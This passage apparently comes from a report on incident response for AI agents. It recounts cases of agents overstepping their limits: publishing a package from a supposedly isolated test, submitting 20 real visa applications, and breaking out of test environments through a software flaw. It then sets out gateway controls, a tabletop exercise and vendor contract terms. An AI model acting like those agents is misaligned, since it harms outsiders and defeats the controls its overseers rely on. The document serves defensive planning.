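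Approval requirements have a bigger weakness when the organisation is wrong about where the agent is running. In the PyPI incident, everyone believed that the test had no internet access, so nobody would have asked for approval to publish a package in what they thought was a simulation.

Hoefer describes a similar mistake. Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. A rule that allowed the model to "submit the form" would have permitted all 20 submissions.

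The rule should therefore depend on the destination, and a network gateway outside the agent's control should enforce it. The gateway would hold anything bound for an address that isn't on the approved list. A supposedly isolated test has an empty list, so the gateway would block its first outgoing connection and alert staff. Anthropic now also advises testers to give the model an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling it that it has no access. If the isolation fails, the instruction still applies, whereas the false claim that it has no access gives the model a reason to think real systems are simulated.

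An agent can also bypass a gateway, as OpenAI's agents did by exploiting an unknown flaw in software that connected their test environment to the outside. The permission rule is good at preventing mistakes by agents that stay within their technical limits, but it does much less to stop an agent that has broken through those limits.

### An exercise with 40 unknown machines

Legal 500 recommends tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an incident without touching live systems, to test whether an organisation can detect and contain an AI-driven threat. An exercise that tests recovery needs to follow the incident long after it is contained.

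In this invented scenario, a laboratory's agent publishes a malicious package at 9 am on a Monday, and 40 machines install it. The code copies any passwords it finds to a collection point. Only the facilitator knows how many machines installed the package, and the players learn each fact by asking whoever would know it. The day counts start from the first notices.

| Stage | Decisions | Owner | Deadline | Evidence |
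|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Stop this agent and similar ones, and ask the registry to remove the package | On-call engineer | 10 am | Time of the agent's last action, and the registry's reply |
| First day | Notify known owners and the national response team, and publish a warning because stolen passwords may still work | Outreach lead for notices, incident lead for the warning | 24 hours after good evidence | Copies of notices, and acknowledgements |
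| First three days | Send indicators and a list of what the code copied, and telephone owners who haven't replied | Outreach lead | Day 3 | Transcript, and the collection point's log |
| First week | Estimate how many machines are missing from the list, and make any reports the law requires | Incident lead | Day 7, or earlier if the law says so | The registry's comparison of the two logs |
| First month | Correct earlier statements, pay the first claims, and publish the count | Incident lead | Day 30 | Written updates, receipts, and owners' confirmations |
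| Third month | Decide whether to restart similar agents and whether recovery is complete | Senior executive | Day 90 | Replay test, outside review, and list of owners not reached |

An alert arrives at 9.20. The facilitator, playing a colleague, says an alert is normal because the test involves hacking. The engineer should pause the agents anyway, and does so at 9.35. The registry doesn't remove the package until 10.10, ten minutes after the deadline, because the number on the contact list is out of date.

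By noon, the laboratory has found 26 machines in the collection point's log. It sends the first notices at 2.35 pm. The registry won't share its users' addresses, but it agrees to compare its download log with the laboratory's list. The registry finds 31 machines and one company's private mirror. Of the 31 machines, 22 are already on the list and nine are new, so the laboratory now knows of 35.

The overlap between the two logs helps to estimate how many affected machines are still missing. The registry's log contains 22 of the 26 machines in the collection log, or about 85%. If its 31 machines are the same share of all the affected machines, the total is 31 divided by 0.85, or about 37. This assumes that a machine missing from one log is no more likely than any other to be missing from the other log. The facilitator has broken that assumption on purpose. Five machines installed the package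 through the mirror, and a firewall stopped them from sending anything to the collection point, so neither log shows them. They turn up on day 12, when the mirror's owner answers.

| Measure | How to count it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | From publication to the agent's last action | 35 minutes |
| Time to removal | From publication to the registry's removal | 70 minutes |
| Time to first notice | From publication to the first direct notice | 5 hours 35 minutes |
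| Share reached by day 7 | Machines whose owners have replied, out of those known | 28 of 35, or 80% |
| Share secured by day 30 | Machines whose owners have confirmed the repairs, out of those known | 30 of 40, or 75% |

The 28 are 80% of the known 35 but only 70% of the true total of 40. The laboratory should publish the estimate of 37 beside the known 35, and say that private mirrors could make the total higher. The last measure matters most, because an owner can acknowledge a notice without replacing the password.

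All three times start when the agent publishes the package. If they started when staff noticed, an organisation that never looked would have nothing to report. OpenAI notified Services Australia about four weeks after it had documented the intrusion, but about twelve weeks after the intrusion itself.

By day 90, the owners of four machines still haven't replied. The laboratory can ask the owners' internet providers to confirm that they forwarded the notices. It should keep control of the collection point's address so nobody else can use it, and it shouldn't call recovery complete for those four machines.

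Organisations will often discover real incidents much later than in this exercise. In a second version, no alert arrives, and the laboratory learns of the incident on day 70, when an outside researcher emails. The players then find out which logs still exist.

### A plan for a company with one rented agent

Harrowby's plan could fit on two pages. It needs the register, a dozen phone numbers, the names of two people who can act, a notice with blanks to fill in, and instructions for switching off the agent and cancelling its passwords. The difficulty is that the vendor holds the transcripts.

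The vendor's standard contract may not protect the organisation. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the biggest providers updated its terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The law firm also describes a bill announced in October, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which could make both the builders of agents and the businesses running them liable when agents hack something. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies check whether their agreements also require notice of incidents that begin in a vendor's environment and reach their own.

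Harrowby could ask for terms like these:

> The vendor will tell Harrowby within 24 hours of learning that an agent working for Harrowby may have affected anyone else. It will keep complete transcripts, tool records and network logs for at least 12 months, and longer if Harrowby asks. It will supply them within 24 hours of a request, in a format that ordinary software can open, and provide an engineer to explain them. Harrowby may share relevant extracts with affected people, their investigators, its insurer and the authorities. These duties continue for 12 months after the contract ends.

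The permission to share extracts is easy to forget. Without it, a confidentiality clause could stop Harrowby from showing an affected retailer what the agent did.

A large vendor may refuse to negotiate with a company this size. If so, Harrowby can compare vendors, export the transcripts itself every night, and give the agent its own accounts, so that the email provider and the marketplace keep separate records of what it does. TechRadar points out that even when a vendor hosts the agent, a company still holds the audit logs of its own cloud and sign-in services. If Harrowby can't get transcripts at all, it should limit the agent to actions that appear in records the company controls.

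Harrowby can do a useful test in about an hour by asking the vendor for the full transcript of one ordinary run from 60 days ago, then noting how long it takes to arrive and whether anyone can read it.

### Does a recovery plan excuse weak prevention?

A laboratory with a well-rehearsed plan might run riskier tests because it expects to clean up afterwards. The worry is reasonable, since the laboratory saves time by isolating its tests less while strangers bear most of the harm. Even a well-prepared recovery also can't undo the copying of a medical record.

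Prevention can fail without warning. In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. A laboratory that put its whole budget into prevention would still have incidents and would handle them badly.

Much of the plan also makes prevention stricter. If the register lists no recovery route for an action, the organisation has to prevent that action, and the permission rule stops the agent from taking it unsupervised. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require developers, deployers and users to secure "the systems they control". Preparing the register shows an organisation how much its agent can change on systems the organisation doesn't control.

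Fast recovery could hide a poor safety record. Anthropic's search found six runs in which a model had broken into real systems, and sending the notices a day sooner would not have changed that number. An organisation should therefore report how often its agents affect outsiders as well as how quickly it responds. The executive who approves restarts should check how often outsiders are affected, and should refuse any test whose staff cite the recovery plan to justify weaker isolation.
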